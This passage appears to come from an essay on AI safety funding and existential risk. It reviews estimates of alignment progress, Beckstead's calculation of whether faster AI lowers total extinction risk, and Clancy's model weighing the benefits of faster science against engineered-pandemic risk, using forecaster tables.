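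*How hard a problem is alignment* estimates progress directly, although the estimate is one person's guess and assumes that the total amount of work is known. The author thinks alignment may be 10 to 20 per cent done, which would leave four to nine times as much work as researchers have finished. If the total amount of finished work doubled every two years, they would need another 4.6 to 6.6 years. Doubling the growth rate would halve that time. The author doubts that alignment will be finished in time and proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, gaining more time.

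The wording of a question can greatly affect experts' forecasts. In a 2016 survey, AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, asked some experts when AI would be able to do several specific jobs and then all human jobs. Their dates for all jobs were much later than the dates other experts gave for all tasks, even though an AI that can do every task should also be able to do every job. A funder should be at least as careful with forecasts of a safety solution, which is harder to define than either of these milestones.

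Researchers can also misjudge their own field. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers significantly overestimated how much their community valued high intelligence and underestimated how much it valued skills such as working well with others. This is a reason for funders to be cautious about one safety researcher's prediction of what the others would do without a grant.

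### Whether faster AI would reduce other risks

People have also used expert judgements as inputs to calculations. In 2015 Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy published such a calculation in a post also titled *Differential technological development*. He wanted to know whether advanced AI would have to become much more dangerous for faster progress to increase the total risk of extinction.

Beckstead took his numbers from people at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, whose median estimate was a 19 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from AI. He spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 and assumed that safe advanced AI would almost eliminate those risks. Getting it a year sooner would then avoid 14/85, or about 0.165, percentage points of other risk. Total risk would increase only if the lost year of preparation raised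 the risk from AI by more than that amount, which is 3.3 per cent of the original 5 points.

Beckstead gave an example in which 20 more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, from 5 to 2.5 per cent. Each lost year would add 0.125 percentage points of risk, which is less than 0.165 points, so faster AI would be slightly safer. If researchers could halve the risk in ten years, each lost year would add 0.25 points and faster AI would be more dangerous. The break-even point is about 15 years. Whether faster AI is safer therefore depends on how quickly safety research reduces risk, the same unknown that Gan had to infer.

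Whether getting AI a year sooner is a net benefit also depends on the size of the risk from AI. If that risk is three times all the others combined, raising it by 0.4 per cent of its value cancels the benefit of the earlier arrival. With the AI Futures Project's estimate of 75 per cent instead of the survey's 5 per cent, an increase of 0.2 per cent would be enough.

The result also depends on the assumption that AI removes other dangers. Beckstead noted that nuclear weapons might remain very destructive. In his 20-year example, faster AI would increase total risk if safe AI removed less than about three quarters of the other risks. Some dangers might also appear only after advanced AI, so getting AI sooner wouldn't shorten the world's exposure to them. Beckstead had little confidence in the survey's estimates, and guessed that its respondents were unusually worried about catastrophes.

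Beckstead varied only when AI arrives, so his uncertain result is a much better reason to hesitate over a general slowdown than over a grant for safety research.

### Whether faster science is worth the danger

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, did a larger calculation about biology, covering the danger that scientific progress will let small groups engineer deadly viruses. He left out dangers from AI itself partly because companies lead that research, whereas he was asking whether to make academic science more effective.

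Clancy compared a world that does a year of science with one that skips it. The extra year of science eventually raises incomes by 0.25 per cent and adds roughly ten weeks to life expectancy, but these benefits take 74 years on average to reach people around the world. The extra year also brings the dangerous period forward by a year. He estimated the danger from a tournament in which biosecurity experts and superforecasters, people with good records of forecasting short-term questions, debated each other's forecasts.

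| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of death per person per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Extra chance at which science stops being worthwhile | 0.13–0.15% | 0.13–0.15% |
| Chance of human extinction per year | 0.00016% | 0.02286% |
| Value of the future above which faster science does net harm | 19,000–91,000 years | 95–472 years |

The last row measures the value of the long-run future in years of the present world's total welfare. If the calculation leaves out extinction, science is clearly worthwhile on both sets of forecasts. Clancy estimates that a dollar spent on science does roughly 60 to 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If the calculation includes extinction, the experts' forecasts reverse the result for anyone who thinks humanity's future is worth more than a few centuries of the present world's welfare.

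Only 14 of the forecasters were biosecurity experts. Clancy prefers the superforecasters, partly because people who were more worried about AI also gave higher chances of disasters such as asteroid impacts, which suggests they were pessimistic in general. In an earlier set of expert forecasts he found, the middle estimates added up to 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, but only one seems to have happened. He admits such evidence is scant.

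He gives the superforecasters a three in four chance of being right. If the experts are right instead, he sees an even chance that new discoveries still affect when the danger begins, and another even chance that faster science can't help to end it. That makes 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about a 6 per cent chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. Someone who gave the experts a three in four chance would get 19 per cent. These probabilities alone can't determine whether to speed up science, because the loss in the bad case could be far larger than the gain in the others.

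More evidence may not soon bring sceptical and worried forecasters closer together on AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a project on which participants each spent 25 to 100 hours. The typical pair of sceptical and worried forecasters disagreed by 22.7 percentage points about the chance of an AI catastrophe. The institute expected the answer to one of the best questions it found, due by 2030, to narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points.

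### Whether faster science favours protection

Clancy also gives an argument that speeding up all of science would help defenders more than attackers. Large organisations can afford new technologies before small groups can, and he assumes that the people who want to cause mass death mostly belong to small groups. Let g be the yearly growth in technological capabilities and T the number of years before small groups can use a new one. The ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities in use is then proportional to

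(1 + g)^T

If T is 20 years, raising g from 2 to 3 per cent improves the ratio by about 22 per cent. But if AI gives small groups immediate access to half of the capabilities they would otherwise wait for, the improvement is only about 8 per cent. The improvement disappears if faster science also shortens the wait from 20 years to a little over 13. The argument is weaker still for AI, where the large organisations developing the most capable systems may be the source of the danger.

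A higher ratio doesn't by itself make up for an earlier danger. In Clancy's model the dangerous period lasts about 50 years on average, so starting it a year early lengthens it by about 2 per cent. To compensate, a programme that speeds up science by a year must also cut the yearly extinction risk by about 2 per cent. He estimates that an ordinary year of science reduces normal death rates by 0.26 per cent. Protective research would have to reduce extinction risk by nearly eight times that percentage, unless faster science also ended the dangerous period sooner.

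That favours research chosen for its protective effect, if people can identify it. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that people could "separate the lions from the lambs" in science. He thought that secrecy in military research worked for perhaps five years, and that any separation of useful from harmful subjects would disappear within a decade. Clancy replies that a few years could be very valuable if transformative AI is near. For example, a five-year head start beginning in October 2026 would last past November 2030, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI.
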